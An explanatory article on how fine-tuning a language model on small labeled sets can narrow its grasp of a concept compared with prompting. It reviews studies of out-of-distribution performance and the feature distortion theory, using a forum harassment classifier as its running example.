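# How fine-tuning on small labeled sets narrows a model's grasp of a concept

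## Prompting, fine-tuning and what it means to lose part of a concept

Fine-tuning means training an already trained AI model further on examples of one task. Developers use it to turn a general-purpose language model into a specialized tool, such as a classifier that flags abusive messages. The fine-tuned model is usually better than the original on cases that resemble the training examples. But on other cases it is sometimes worse than the original was when given only a description of the task, as if it had lost part of the concept during training.

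A language model gets its general abilities from pretraining. Developers train it to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text by gradually adjusting its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. The text isn't labeled, but it includes insults, moderators' rules, court reports and novels with blackmailers in them. To predict such material well, a model needs internal features that respond differently to a threat and to a joke. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3, describes pretraining as building a wide range of skills that the model later draws on as its input requires.

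Prompting uses those features without changing the model's weights. A user writes "Does this message harass its recipient?", adds the message, and compares the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no". Researchers call this method zero-shot if the prompt contains only a description, and in-context learning if it also contains worked examples. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fit in GPT-3's input. Many of the models that people prompt today have also been trained to follow instructions. The *starting model* is the model just before the fine-tuning in question, whether or not it has already had such training.

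### How fine-tuning changes the weights

For each labeled example, the model produces a raw score for every category, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct label. It is about 0.1 if that probability was 90%, and about 2.3 if it was 10%. The training program calculates which small change to each weight would lower the average loss on a batch of examples, makes those changes, and moves to the next batch. Messages outside the labeled set do not affect the calculation. Brown and colleagues warned in 2020 that the potential to exploit accidental regularities in the training data grows as the model becomes more expressive and the data becomes narrower.

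How much of the model moves depends on the method. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write a classifier as two parts,

score(*x*) = *v* · *g*(*x*),

where *g* turns the input *x* into a list of features and the "head" *v* weighs them up. Full fine-tuning updates both parts. A linear probe trains only *v* and leaves *g* exactly as pretraining left it. That makes it a cheap classifier, and also a measuring instrument, since it can only pick out distinctions that the features already make.

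LoRA (low-rank adaptation) lies between prompting and full fine-tuning. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze each original weight matrix *W*₀ and train two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, beside it, so that the layer computes *W*₀*x* + *BAx*. If *W*₀ has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it holds about a million numbers, while *B* and *A* at rank 16 hold about 33,000 in total. Subtracting *BA* restores the original model. But while *BA* is in place, it acts on every input, so the model's behavior can change even on inputs unlike anything in the training set, although the original weights are frozen.

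Labeled sets can be very small. In 2020 Brown and colleagues put the typical size at thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, sets the minimum at 10 and reports improvements from 50 to 100. (OpenAI is leaving this business: OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives January 6, 2027 as the date on which its remaining customers lose the ability to start new fine-tuning jobs. Anyone can still fine-tune models whose weights are public.)

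There are good reasons to fine-tune. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the methods used for prediction tasks in 24 language-processing papers with a prompted model called Jev. Prompted Jev matched or beat the paper's method on 12 of 46 test sets. In a smaller comparison with 500 training labels per task, LoRA fine-tuning of an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, closed a median 97% of the gap between prompted Jev and the paper's method. These results come from the papers' own test sets, though, where the cases mostly resemble the training cases.

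### A harassment classifier with 200 examples

Suppose a forum's moderators want a harassment classifier and have time to label 200 messages. They mark 100 as ordinary and 100 as harassment. Of the harassing messages, 96 contain open abuse, mostly slurs and insults. The other four are veiled threats, such as "Lovely house. Shame about the lock on the back door."

No single word in that message is hostile, but a prompted model may well flag it if the description of harassment mentions implied threats, because pretraining text contains many politely worded threats. The labeled set gives much weaker guidance, since a rule based only on abusive words fits 196 of the 200 examples and each veiled threat has a weight of only 1/200 in the average loss.

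New messages collected from the same forum in the same way are *in-distribution* for this classifier. Messages that differ from the labeled set in some specified way are *out-of-distribution*, and they can differ in at least four ways.

The wording or source of the inputs can change while the right answers stay the same. For example, the forum's classifier might be moved to an office chat system, where bullies write in complete sentences. This is called covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs *p*(*x*) changes but the labeling *p*(*y*|*x*) does not, in the notation of *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021). *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) illustrates it with a classifier trained on photographs of dogs that then has to recognize drawings of them.

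Category frequencies can change too. Half of the 200 labeled messages are harassment, whereas on a live forum the share might be 1%. This is called label shift, where *p*(*y*) changes but the messages within each category look the same. The mix within a category can also change. For example, veiled threats could rise from 4% of harassing messages to 30%.

The shift caused by new categories is harder to name. Suppose users start publishing each other's home addresses, which none of the 200 examples covers. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* classifies new classes as a change in the inputs, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats them as a label shift, so the technical terms help little here. The starting model may already have learned what such a post is during pretraining, even though the labeled set has no examples of one.

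Finally, the definition of the concept can change, which researchers call concept shift. If the forum decides that insults between friends no longer count, the same message needs a different label. According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), any remedy must include a later stage of learning that informs the model of the change. A prompted model may need only one new sentence in its prompt.

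Annotators may also use definitions they don't state. In one hate-speech dataset that Šuppa and Kopčan examined, annotators had used the label "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote in-group supremacy and hate groups. Going by the label's name, Jev applied it to 85 test posts, compared with the annotators' 150. Šuppa and Kopčan attributed 18 of Jev's 34 shortfalls mainly to such unstated conventions. Fine-tuning does better in these cases because the model learns the annotators' definition from the examples. That becomes a problem when the classifier is used on data labeled under a different definition. A lower score there doesn't show that the model has lost anything, since it may still be applying the old definition perfectly.

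### Reading the scores

*Accuracy* is the share of all cases that a classifier labels correctly. *Recall* is the share of a category's true members that it finds, and *precision* is the share of the cases it assigns to the category that actually belong there. *F1* combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high. *Macro-F1* averages the F1 scores of all categories, so a category with four members counts as much as one with a hundred. *AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen harassing message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. It does not depend on the threshold for flagging.

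The choice of metric matters a good deal for veiled threats. If a classifier sorts the forum's 200 messages into ordinary, open abuse and veiled threat, and its only errors are labeling all four veiled threats as ordinary, its accuracy is 98%. But its recall on veiled threats is zero, and its macro-F1 is 66 out of 100.

### Erosion and the generalization gap

People often describe a fine-tuned model as "failing to generalize", and the phrase runs together two quantities.

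The *generalization gap* concerns one model on two tests. It is the model's in-distribution score minus its out-of-distribution score. *Erosion* concerns two models on one test. It is the amount by which the fine-tuned model scores below its own prompted starting model on out-of-distribution cases of the concept. Some invented scores show how far apart they can come:

| Model | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Generalization gap | Erosion |
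|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted starting model | 78 | 74 | 4 | – |
| Fine-tuned version A | 92 | 68 | 24 | 6 |
| Fine-tuned version B | 92 | 80 | 12 | none |

Version A scores six points lower than the forum could have achieved just by writing a prompt. Version B is a better classifier than the prompted model on both tests, even though its generalization gap is three times as wide. The gap is wide because fine-tuning helped a lot on familiar messages and only somewhat on unfamiliar ones.

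The prompted model's four-point gap probably means that the second test is a bit harder. The model learned nothing from the forum's 200 examples, so they don't make either test closer to its training. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a dataset in which the word "cat" happens to go with the label "contradiction". A model trained without any labeled examples containing "cat" cannot learn that coincidence.

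A study therefore can't show erosion without testing the prompted starting model, however large the drop it reports. Kumar and colleagues mention an image model that scored 98% on the photo collection used for its fine-tuning and 82% on another, but these scores don't show how well the model could have recognized the second collection before fine-tuning. Comparing fine-tuned models with each other doesn't show erosion either. Liu and colleagues compare models with equal in-distribution scores and count the one with the higher out-of-distribution score as more robust. By that standard, version B beats version A by 12 points, but without the prompted model's score of 74, nobody could tell that A had fallen below its starting point and B had risen above it.

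Comparing a fine-tuned model with a different prompted model doesn't show whether fine-tuning narrowed its grasp of a concept. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained small models of 400 million weights to label prompts as safe or unsafe, and compared them with a prompted model about twenty times larger. On adversarial prompts, written to slip past safety checks, the trained models scored 8 to 23 points below the large one. This gap doesn't show that training weakened their grasp of the concept, because before training the small models were at chance, with balanced accuracy (the average of the recall on the two classes) of 51% and 47%, compared with 54% to 70% afterwards. They had almost no prompted grasp of the concept to lose, so the result is little evidence of what fine-tuning does to a model that already has such a grasp.

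Even a comparison with the right starting model can miss erosion if the test data are too similar to the training data. OpenAI sensibly tells developers to check whether the fine-tuned model outperforms the base model, and suggests holding back part of the collected dataset to do so. This tests the model only on the kind of data it was trained on. If the forum held back 40 of its 200 messages at random, they would include 0.8 veiled threats on average.

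*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) comes closer to the right design because it compares the same model with and without fine-tuning. It tests Latxa 70B, a large language model, as a grader of other models' answers, first with a prompt alone and then after one, two and three passes of fine-tuning on data from a different domain. Fine-tuning brought modest gains on criteria such as conciseness and readability, but agreement generally fell on the others, including factuality, so the model did lose some of its ability.

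The measured erosion still depends on the prompt given to the starting model. A careless prompt makes that model look weak and hides the erosion, so a fair baseline uses a prompt that describes the concept about as fully as the labels do.

An average score can also hide what a model has forgotten. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore compare a model before and after training question by question in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They measure the share of questions that go from right to wrong separately from the share that go from wrong to right. As they put it, knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. Likewise, a harassment classifier could get better at detecting insults but miss every veiled threat it used to catch, while its average score stayed the same. The raw share of right-to-wrong changes must be corrected for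 chance, because two classifiers that guess at random between two labels would show 25% "forgetting" between them.

The older name for such losses is catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen described in 1989 how a neural network that learns something new can abruptly lose what it learned earlier. Erosion is narrower because it concerns the concept that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. It also differs from concept forgetting. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues, 2023) uses that term for a drop in what a linear probe can recognize outside the fine-tuning data. The severity of catastrophic forgetting varies in practice. Across almost 30 combinations of model and training method, Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate losses, far smaller than earlier research on sequential training had led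 them to expect. Most of those training runs were large and professionally built, unlike a forum's fine-tuning on 200 labeled messages.

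## How fine-tuned and prompted models compare on unfamiliar data

Researchers have compared fine-tuning with prompting since GPT-3 appeared in 2020, often with contradictory results. One reason is that many of them used a different model for each method. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues mention a study that compared a prompted GPT-3 with a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. GPT-3 did much better on unfamiliar data, but it was also 500 times as large, so nobody could tell whether prompting or size had made the difference.

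Few of these experiments can show that fine-tuning erodes a model's grasp of a concept, because the model must already do reasonably well on the unfamiliar data when prompted, before any fine-tuning. Most of the carefully controlled experiments use either weak models or material that no model could know from pretraining.

### One model and the same examples

In 2023 Mosbach and colleagues compared fine-tuning and prompting on models of the same size. They used seven of Meta's open OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion weights. They gave each model 16 labeled examples, either in its prompt or as training data, and repeated this with ten different sets of examples.

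The main task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. The training pairs came from two standard collections, RTE and MNLI, and the unfamiliar pairs came from HANS, which was designed to expose the shortcut of judging by shared words. In HANS the two sentences share nearly all their words, whether or not one implies the other. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" doesn't imply "The judge thanked the lawyer", but a model using the shortcut would answer that it does. A harassment classifier that relies on abusive words has the same kind of weakness.

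The table gives the fine-tuned version's accuracy on HANS minus the prompted version's, in percentage points:

| Model size (weights) | 16 examples from RTE | 16 examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0 | 0 |
| 350 million | +1 | 0 |
| 1.3 billion | +2 | +1 |
| 2.7 billion | +3 | +1 |
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Mosbach and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning and prompting generalize about equally well, with fine-tuning often ahead. This is good evidence against the view that fine-tuning always makes a model brittle. It is weaker evidence about whether fine-tuning erodes what a model already grasps, because most of these models could hardly do the task from a prompt. When prompted with MNLI examples, most did little better on HANS than always giving the more common answer would. Only the largest did well, and only in four runs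 out of ten. The big gains from fine-tuning at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters therefore came from models that had little ability to lose. At 30 billion, where prompting had begun to work, fine-tuning no longer had a lead.

The outcome also depends on when training stops, because a fine-tuning run produces a series of versions of the model to choose from. When Mosbach and colleagues picked the version with the best score on familiar pairs, as in the table, only the largest models did well on HANS. When they picked by the HANS score itself, smaller models did well too, but that method uses the test answers to choose the version. A small labeled sample of the unfamiliar data may be enough for choosing. In runs with the 13-billion-weight model, the score on 50 random HANS pairs had a correlation of 0.99 with the score on the whole test set. Moderators who want to move their classifier to an office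 chat system could therefore learn a lot by labeling 50 chat messages first, provided that enough of the 50 are harassment.

Training on more examples, up to the maximum tested of 128, improved the larger OPT models on HANS, while the smallest models improved only on familiar pairs. Pythia, a second family of models, gave similar results, with fine-tuning scoring zero to eight points higher than prompting at equal model size. LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning.

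OPT is now an old model, and its prompt had room for only about 2,000 word fragments, too few for 32 examples from RTE. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on 18 newer open models of up to 13 billion weights, using 1 to 1,024 examples, as far as each model's prompt allowed. Of the earlier studies that favored prompting, one had fine-tuned its models for a single pass through the data and another for two to five passes. Ghosh and colleagues allowed up to 50 passes and used the best one.

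Ghosh and colleagues tested models on invented languages, made up of strings of digits or letters that follow a hidden grammar. A model has learned such a language if it assigns a higher probability to a valid string than to the same kind of string with one symbol wrong. They measured this as an AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the average scores for the model families ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral.

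Then the team changed between one and five rules of the grammar and tested the models on strings from the altered languages. Fine-tuning lost its advantage, and the two methods scored almost equally throughout. Both did well on the language with one changed rule and poorly on the more distant ones.

This is the cleanest comparison so far, but it provides little evidence about erosion. Ghosh and colleagues chose invented languages because no model could have seen them in pretraining, so there was no earlier grasp for fine-tuning to damage. The altered grammars pose a second problem, because a string that follows a new rule breaks the old one, and a model that had learned the original language perfectly should reject it. The test is therefore more like a forum changing its definition of harassment than a forum encountering a new kind of harassment.

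In an appendix, Ghosh and colleagues also tested ordinary English, using sentence pairs from MNLI. Fine-tuning beat prompting both on familiar genres of text and on genres missing from the examples. They distrust this result, partly because one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, did so much better than the others that its pretraining data may have included the test data. That could well explain why Qwen beat the other models, but it is less clear why it would make a fine-tuned model beat a prompted version of itself. Ghosh and colleagues still recommend prompting for unfamiliar data, because they argue that unchanged weights retain the model's general understanding of language. That may be right, but in their tests the two methods tied in one setting and fine-tuning won in the other.

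### Facts that a model can use only in one direction

By far the largest advantage for prompting comes from experiments on newly learned facts. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tests Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. One dataset has 3,600 sentences about fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always comes before the description, as in a sentence that introduces Daphne Barrington as the director of the film "A Journey Through Time". In the test, the model is given the description and must choose from four names.

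Gemini got nearly all of these questions right with the whole training set in its prompt, but almost none right after fine-tuning on the same sentences. With neither the prompt nor the fine-tuning, it scored near chance, or about 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse than chance because it had learned which names tend to end a sentence, and this outweighed everything else in the input. The training set also included celebrities whose descriptions came before their names, and the model always gave the highest probability to one of those names.

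Results this extreme are not typical, even within the same study. When the facts were comparisons between made-up things ("femp are more dangerous than glon"), prompting had a smaller lead on the reversed questions. Lampinen and colleagues also built a set of related facts about 110 categories, modeled on real animals and objects but with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals on this set, and they suggest that the related facts helped. For example, a model trained on the fact that eagles have wings can guess that an eagle is a type of bird, even if its training data states that relationship only as "birds include eagles". For categories with only one fact in the training set, both methods did poorly, and prompting added very little.

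Lampinen and colleagues then used prompting to improve fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, they had a model rephrase and reverse each training sentence. They also put the full training set into the prompt, pointed to one document, and had the model write out what followed from that document combined with the others. They added this text to the training data. On the celebrity data, fine-tuning on the enlarged set did about as well as prompting, and on the web of nonsense facts it did better in many cases. The prompted model could already draw these inferences, and writing them out turned them into training examples.

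The same method might work for classifiers. For example, a forum could ask the starting model to rewrite each labeled threat in several tones, then train on the results. But Lampinen and colleagues tested knowledge of facts and a few invented procedures. They used nonsense words for much the same reason that Ghosh and colleagues used invented languages, so their experiments show how flexibly a model can use new information, not what happens to a concept it already had.

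### The same task with data from a new source

Stance classification gives more direct evidence. The task is to decide whether a message supports, opposes or is neutral toward a target, such as a politician, a rumor or a company merger. Pretraining text is full of people taking sides, so a language model should have some grasp of the concept before fine-tuning.

In *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Open-Sourced Large Language Models for Stance Classification*, Cruickshank and Ng (2023) collected six sets of labeled tweets. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on five of the sets and tested it on the sixth, so the test tweets always came from an unfamiliar source. The training data contained thousands of tweets, many more than the few hundred labels a small forum might have. The prompt, which was the same before and after fine-tuning, defined stance, named the target and listed the permitted answers.

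The table shows macro-F1 on four of the held-out sets, before and after fine-tuning:

| Starting model | COVID-19 misconceptions | Rumors about disasters and unrest | 2016 US election | Climate, abortion and other issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-Alpaca 11B | 36 → 40 | 22 → 35 | 48 → 29 | 64 → 19 |
| UL2 20B | 50 → 27 | 30 → 21 | 46 → 43 | 68 → 47 |
| Mistral 7B | 42 → 41 | 29 → 45 | 49 → 46 | 51 → 45 |
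| Llama-2 7B Chat | 19 → 34 | 20 → 34 | 39 → 33 | 42 → 29 |

The fine-tuned model did worse than its own prompted starting model in 11 of the 16 cases, which is erosion in the strict sense. The losses range from 1 to 45 points. Flan-Alpaca scored only 19 on the last set, which a classifier could match by giving every tweet the same label, if that label were right for 40% of them.

In all ten cases where the prompted model scored 39 or higher, fine-tuning made it worse. In five of the six cases where the prompted model scored below 39, fine-tuning helped. This pattern is consistent with the idea that a model needs a decent grasp of the concept before fine-tuning can erode it, but sixteen cases from four models is a small sample.

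Cruickshank and Ng raise a rival explanation, which is that the datasets define stance differently. In the election set and the set on social issues, stance is an opinion for or against a person or cause. In the other four, it is mostly whether a tweet supports or denies a claim. The merger tweets outnumber all the others combined, so they dominated the training data if the team used every tweet. A fine-tuned model might then have judged opinions about abortion as if they were claims about a merger. This would still be a loss for the user, because the prompt stated the task and the model followed it better before fine-tuning. But the model would have been applying the wrong definition of stance, and might still have retained the right one.

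Other details suggest that the experiment doesn't exaggerate the damage from fine-tuning. Cruickshank and Ng stopped training when the loss on the held-out set was lowest, which gave the fine-tuned models an advantage because that set was also the test data. The prompt in the table was often not the best one they tried. With a few worked examples in its prompt, Flan-Alpaca scored 60 on the election tweets and 49 on the COVID-19 tweets, both well above its fine-tuned scores. If each model had used its best prompt, fine-tuning would have been worse in 12 of 16 cases, although picking the best prompt after seeing the scores favors prompting. However, any answer without exactly one valid label counted as neutral, so formatting errors could explain some of the fine-tuned models' lower scores.

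In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning did better on classification than the earlier work had suggested. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of one task and tested it on other datasets for the same task. For example, they trained a model to recognize paraphrases in one collection and tested it on two others. On paraphrases and on sentence pairs like those in MNLI, the fine-tuned models consistently beat the original model with prompting. On sentiment, where they trained on Amazon reviews and tested on other review collections, the best fine-tuned versions matched it.

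Sentiment is also the task that Llama-2 already did well before fine-tuning. Even on familiar Amazon reviews, the fine-tuned models did slightly worse than the original model with examples in its prompt. Yang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning adds little in such cases and can do harm. This fits the stance results, although the losses here are much smaller.

The results were different for writing tasks. Yang and colleagues trained models to summarize news articles and tested them on scientific peer reviews and on news from another source. They also trained models to write questions about everyday social situations and tested them on tweets and science texts. The fine-tuned models did worse than the starting model on all four unfamiliar datasets, however many examples the prompt contained. Models trained on classification did worst at writing, with scores close to zero, because they mostly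 produced labels instead of summaries or questions.

Yang and colleagues think the difference comes from the number of possible outputs. A sentiment classifier has two possible answers wherever its reviews come from, but a good summary of a peer review looks very different from a good summary of a news story. The scoring probably matters too. For classification, the team compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so a model wasn't penalized for losing the ability to write anything else. Some of the lost ability was also easy to restore. All the prompts in the first experiment began with the same symbols, and when the team changed this, a model trained on Amazon reviews could summarize again, though it still failed at writing questions.

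Yang and colleagues also tried putting one or two worked examples into every training input. This improved results on unfamiliar data for writing tasks. On peer reviews, the model trained with one example per input beat the starting model. The weights also changed less, by about 20% on average for summarizing. For classification, training with the extra examples did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, possibly because a model can copy a label from the examples in its input without reading the text.

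Llama-2 kept or improved its skill on new classification data, while the stance models lost theirs. This may be partly because the definition of a paraphrase is fairly consistent between two paraphrase collections, while the definition of stance varies across stance datasets. The starting models also differ. Most of those that Cruickshank and Ng fine-tuned had already been trained to follow instructions, so they had more prompted skill to lose than a model fresh from pretraining.

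### When the labels come in different proportions

New data can also have a different mix of categories. If 70% of the training tweets are neutral, a model can lower its average loss by favoring "neutral" when the text is ambiguous. This bias makes it less accurate on data where neutral tweets are rare.

*Bridging Topic, Domain, and Language Shifts* (Waldis and Gurevych, 2023) tested models on eleven classification tasks, each time withholding a topic, a type of text or a language from the training data and using it as the test. On the English tasks, the study compared fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa-v3, a small model, with ChatGPT, prompted with the four training examples most similar to each test case. The fine-tuned models did better on average. ChatGPT did better on two tasks where the proportions of the labels differed sharply between training and test data, one on stance and one on whether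 a sentence implies another.

This is not clear evidence of erosion, because ChatGPT is not the model that Waldis and Gurevych fine-tuned and, as they point out, it may have seen some of the test data in pretraining. They also tested DeBERTa-v3 and two similar small models from a prompt alone, and all three did better on all eleven tasks after fine-tuning. DeBERTa-v3's average F1 on unfamiliar data rose from 50.6 to 74.6 with a form of fine-tuning that keeps the prompt.

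A fine-tuned model can score much lower on unfamiliar data than on familiar data and still do better than the same model when prompted. On the stance task, fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 scored 70.1 on familiar data and 33.0 on unfamiliar data, a generalization gap of 37 points, but when prompted it scored only 26.5 on the unfamiliar data. The gains from fine-tuning were smallest on the two tasks where label proportions differed greatly between the familiar and unfamiliar data, at about six points each, compared with 34 points on a task about classifying arguments. So for these small models, a shift in label proportions reduced the benefit of fine-tuning but did not turn it into a loss. This may not hold for a model that starts out much stronger, since a habit that lowers its score by ten points would outweigh a gain of six.

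### The case for fine-tuning

A forum usually wants the best classifier it can afford, and on familiar data that is often a fine-tuned one. *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (Bucher and Martini, 2024) compares several small fine-tuned models with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Opus, which were prompted without examples. The four tasks came from political science: classifying the tone of economic news in *The New York Times*, the stance of tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, emotions in German political texts, and the positions of nationalist parties on European integration. The small fine-tuned models did better on all four, by the widest margins on the more specialized tasks.

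Bucher and Martini explain the small models' better results by arguing that prompting works well only if pretraining included enough examples of the task, and that for most classification tasks it didn't. This is plausible for party positions on European integration but seems less likely for harassment, which pretraining text covers extensively. The small models were also trained on data from the same application they were tested on, so their advantage was measured on familiar cases.

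Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2025) report in their subtitle that small specialized models need 100 labeled samples to break even with large general ones on text classification. The break-even point depends on the models and the kind of test data, so a forum with 200 labels can't assume it has enough. A classifier trained on 100 labels that include only two veiled threats could pass the break-even point on insults and never reach it on veiled threats. As Ghosh and colleagues note, this line of research compares small fine-tuned models with larger prompted ones, so it can't show what fine-tuning did to either.

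Bucher and Martini compared fine-tuned models with prompted GPT-4 and the first Claude Opus, which are far behind the models of late 2026, so the margins they found are out of date. Their finding that the fine-tuned models did better has held up better than the margins, and Šuppa and Kopčan's LoRA results from 2026 support it. Anyone who can collect labels from the setting where the classifier will be used, and expects that setting to stay much the same, still has good reason to fine-tune.

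### Where erosion appears and where nobody has looked

In the clearest cases of erosion, the starting model could already do the task fairly well from a prompt, and the new data called for a somewhat different kind of answer than the training data did. Both conditions held for the stance datasets with their competing definitions, and for Llama-2 when it had to summarize peer reviews after training on news. They may also have held for the grader Latxa, which lost agreement on factuality after fine-tuning on another domain.

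When the starting model could hardly do the task, fine-tuning almost always helped, even on unfamiliar data. This was true of the small models Waldis and Gurevych tested and of most sizes of OPT. Fine-tuning also helped Llama-2 when the new dataset used nearly the same definition as the old one, as with paraphrases. Experiments with invented languages could not show erosion, because the models had no prior knowledge of those languages to lose.

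As starting models improve, fine-tuning should cause erosion on more tasks, because it will have more to damage and less to add. The OPT results partly support this, since fine-tuning's lead vanished at the largest size. But the larger OPT models generalized better after fine-tuning than the smaller ones did, so stronger models may also be harder to damage. These studies don't show which effect is larger. Ghosh and colleagues tested models only up to 13 billion weights and left out those trained to follow instructions. Lampinen and colleagues used a larger commercial model, but only for new facts and procedures.

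None of these studies tests the forum's situation either, which combines a capable, instruction-following model, a concept the model already understands, and about 200 labels. Mosbach and colleagues used 2 to 128 examples, but with models that could barely do the task from a prompt. Cruickshank and Ng used thousands of examples, as did Yang and colleagues. Training on a few hundred examples changes the weights less than training on thousands, which might protect the concept, but it also provides less evidence to distinguish the right rule from a crude one. And because all of these studies report averages over whole datasets, a model in any of them could have stopped recognizing veiled threats without anyone noticing.

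## How training on few examples distorts features learned earlier

The stance and summarization results show that fine-tuning can make a model lose some of its earlier ability, but they don't show how. The best-known explanation is what Kumar and colleagues call *feature distortion*. Training changes a model's features only in directions that the training examples cover, but a change to the output layer, or head, affects the score of every input. The head ends up matched to the altered features and fits badly with the features that training left unchanged.

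### An example with two inputs

A model with three weights is enough to show the effect. It computes

score = *v*(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂),

where *b*₁ and *b*₂ combine the input into a single feature and *v* is the head. For the forum, *x*₁ could be the amount of open abuse in a message and *x*₂ the amount of veiled threat. Suppose both count equally, so that the right score is *x*₁ + *x*₂, and suppose pretraining has already produced the right feature, with *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 1. The head is new and starts at *v* = 0.

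Every training message contains open abuse and nothing else, so the input is always (1, 0) and the correct score is 1. The squared error is (*vb*₁ − 1)². It doesn't involve *b*₂, which therefore stays at 1. If training moves in extremely small steps (gradient flow), the other two weights change at the rates

d*v*/d*t* = −2(*vb*₁ − 1)*b*₁ and d*b*₁/d*t* = −2(*vb*₁ − 1)*v*.

The first rate times *v* equals the second rate times *b*₁, so *v*² and *b*₁² grow equally fast and *v*² − *b*₁² stays at its starting value of −1. Training ends when *vb*₁ = 1, and the only positive solution to both conditions is *b*₁ ≈ 1.272 and *v* ≈ 0.786.

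The model now scores open abuse at exactly 1 but a purely veiled threat, (0, 1), at 0.786. Because *b*₁ grew, a smaller *v* was enough to fit the training messages, and that *v* is too small for *b*₂. A linear probe, which trains *v* alone, ends at *v* = 1 and scores both messages correctly.

Stopping early wouldn't help, because *v* climbs from 0 and never passes 0.786, and veiled threats get the right score only when *v* is 1. If training continued until *v* reached 1, *b*₁ would be 1.414 and so would the score for open abuse, so the two scores are never right at the same time.

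Fine-tuning improved the model's score for veiled threats, since the model scored every message at 0 when *v* = 0, so this isn't erosion. The model only falls short of what a linear probe could have achieved with the same features. Whether the shortfall matters depends on the threshold. A forum that flags every message scoring above 0.5 would still catch the threat.

### What the theorem assumes

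Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for models with many features. They have in mind inputs with perhaps 10,000 dimensions, 100 features, and training examples that cover 5,000 directions. In any direction that the training examples don't cover, the gradient is zero and the features stay as they were. The theorem puts a floor under the average squared error *L* on unfamiliar data, at every moment of training:

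√*L* ≥ √*σ* × [ (cos *θ* / √*k*) × min(*φ*, *φ*²/‖*w*‖) / (1 + ‖*w*‖)² − *ε* ].

Here *k* is the number of features and *w* is the ideal set of weights for the whole model. The quantity *φ* measures how far the head starts from the ideal head, and *ε* bounds how far the pretrained features are from ideal ones. The term cos *θ* measures how much the pretrained features depend on directions missing from the training data, and *σ* measures how much the unfamiliar data vary in the direction where they vary least.

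The proof generalizes the argument about *v* reaching 1. For the model to perform well in untrained directions, the head has to come close to the ideal head. If the head starts far away, training can't move it there without also changing the features in the trained directions, which produces errors in those directions instead.

The result depends on good features. If *ε* is large, the right-hand side is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing. Fine-tuning can then be the better method. In the small example, if pretraining had left *b*₁ at 0.5, a linear probe would need *v* = 2 to fit the training messages, and it would score veiled threats at 2, twice the correct value. Full fine-tuning would correct *b*₁ and end at *v* ≈ 0.94, close to the correct value of 1.

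The unfamiliar data must also contain directions that the training data lack. Otherwise the distorted features do no harm, and fine-tuning benefits from being able to adjust them. The proof covers only linear networks trained on squared error, so it gives reason to expect distortion in real models but doesn't guarantee it.

The proof that a linear probe does better than fine-tuning requires the training examples to cover more directions than the model has features. Two hundred forum messages cover at most 200 directions, while a language model usually has thousands of features in each layer. So many different heads would fit all 200 labels, including heads that rely almost entirely on insults. The lower bound on the error of fine-tuning still holds, but the linear probe is no longer a safe alternative.

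### Tests on images

Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on image classifiers, using ten datasets that differ from the training data. The table gives average accuracy in percent, then the accuracy on four of the ten datasets. The last column is for a combined method that trains the head first and then the whole model.

| Test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | Head first, then everything |
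|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution average | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Out-of-distribution average | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Trained on sketches, tested on photos, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Trained on some kinds of bear and other animals, tested on other kinds | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Trained on satellite images of North America, tested on Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
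| New photos collected in nearly the same way as the training photos | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

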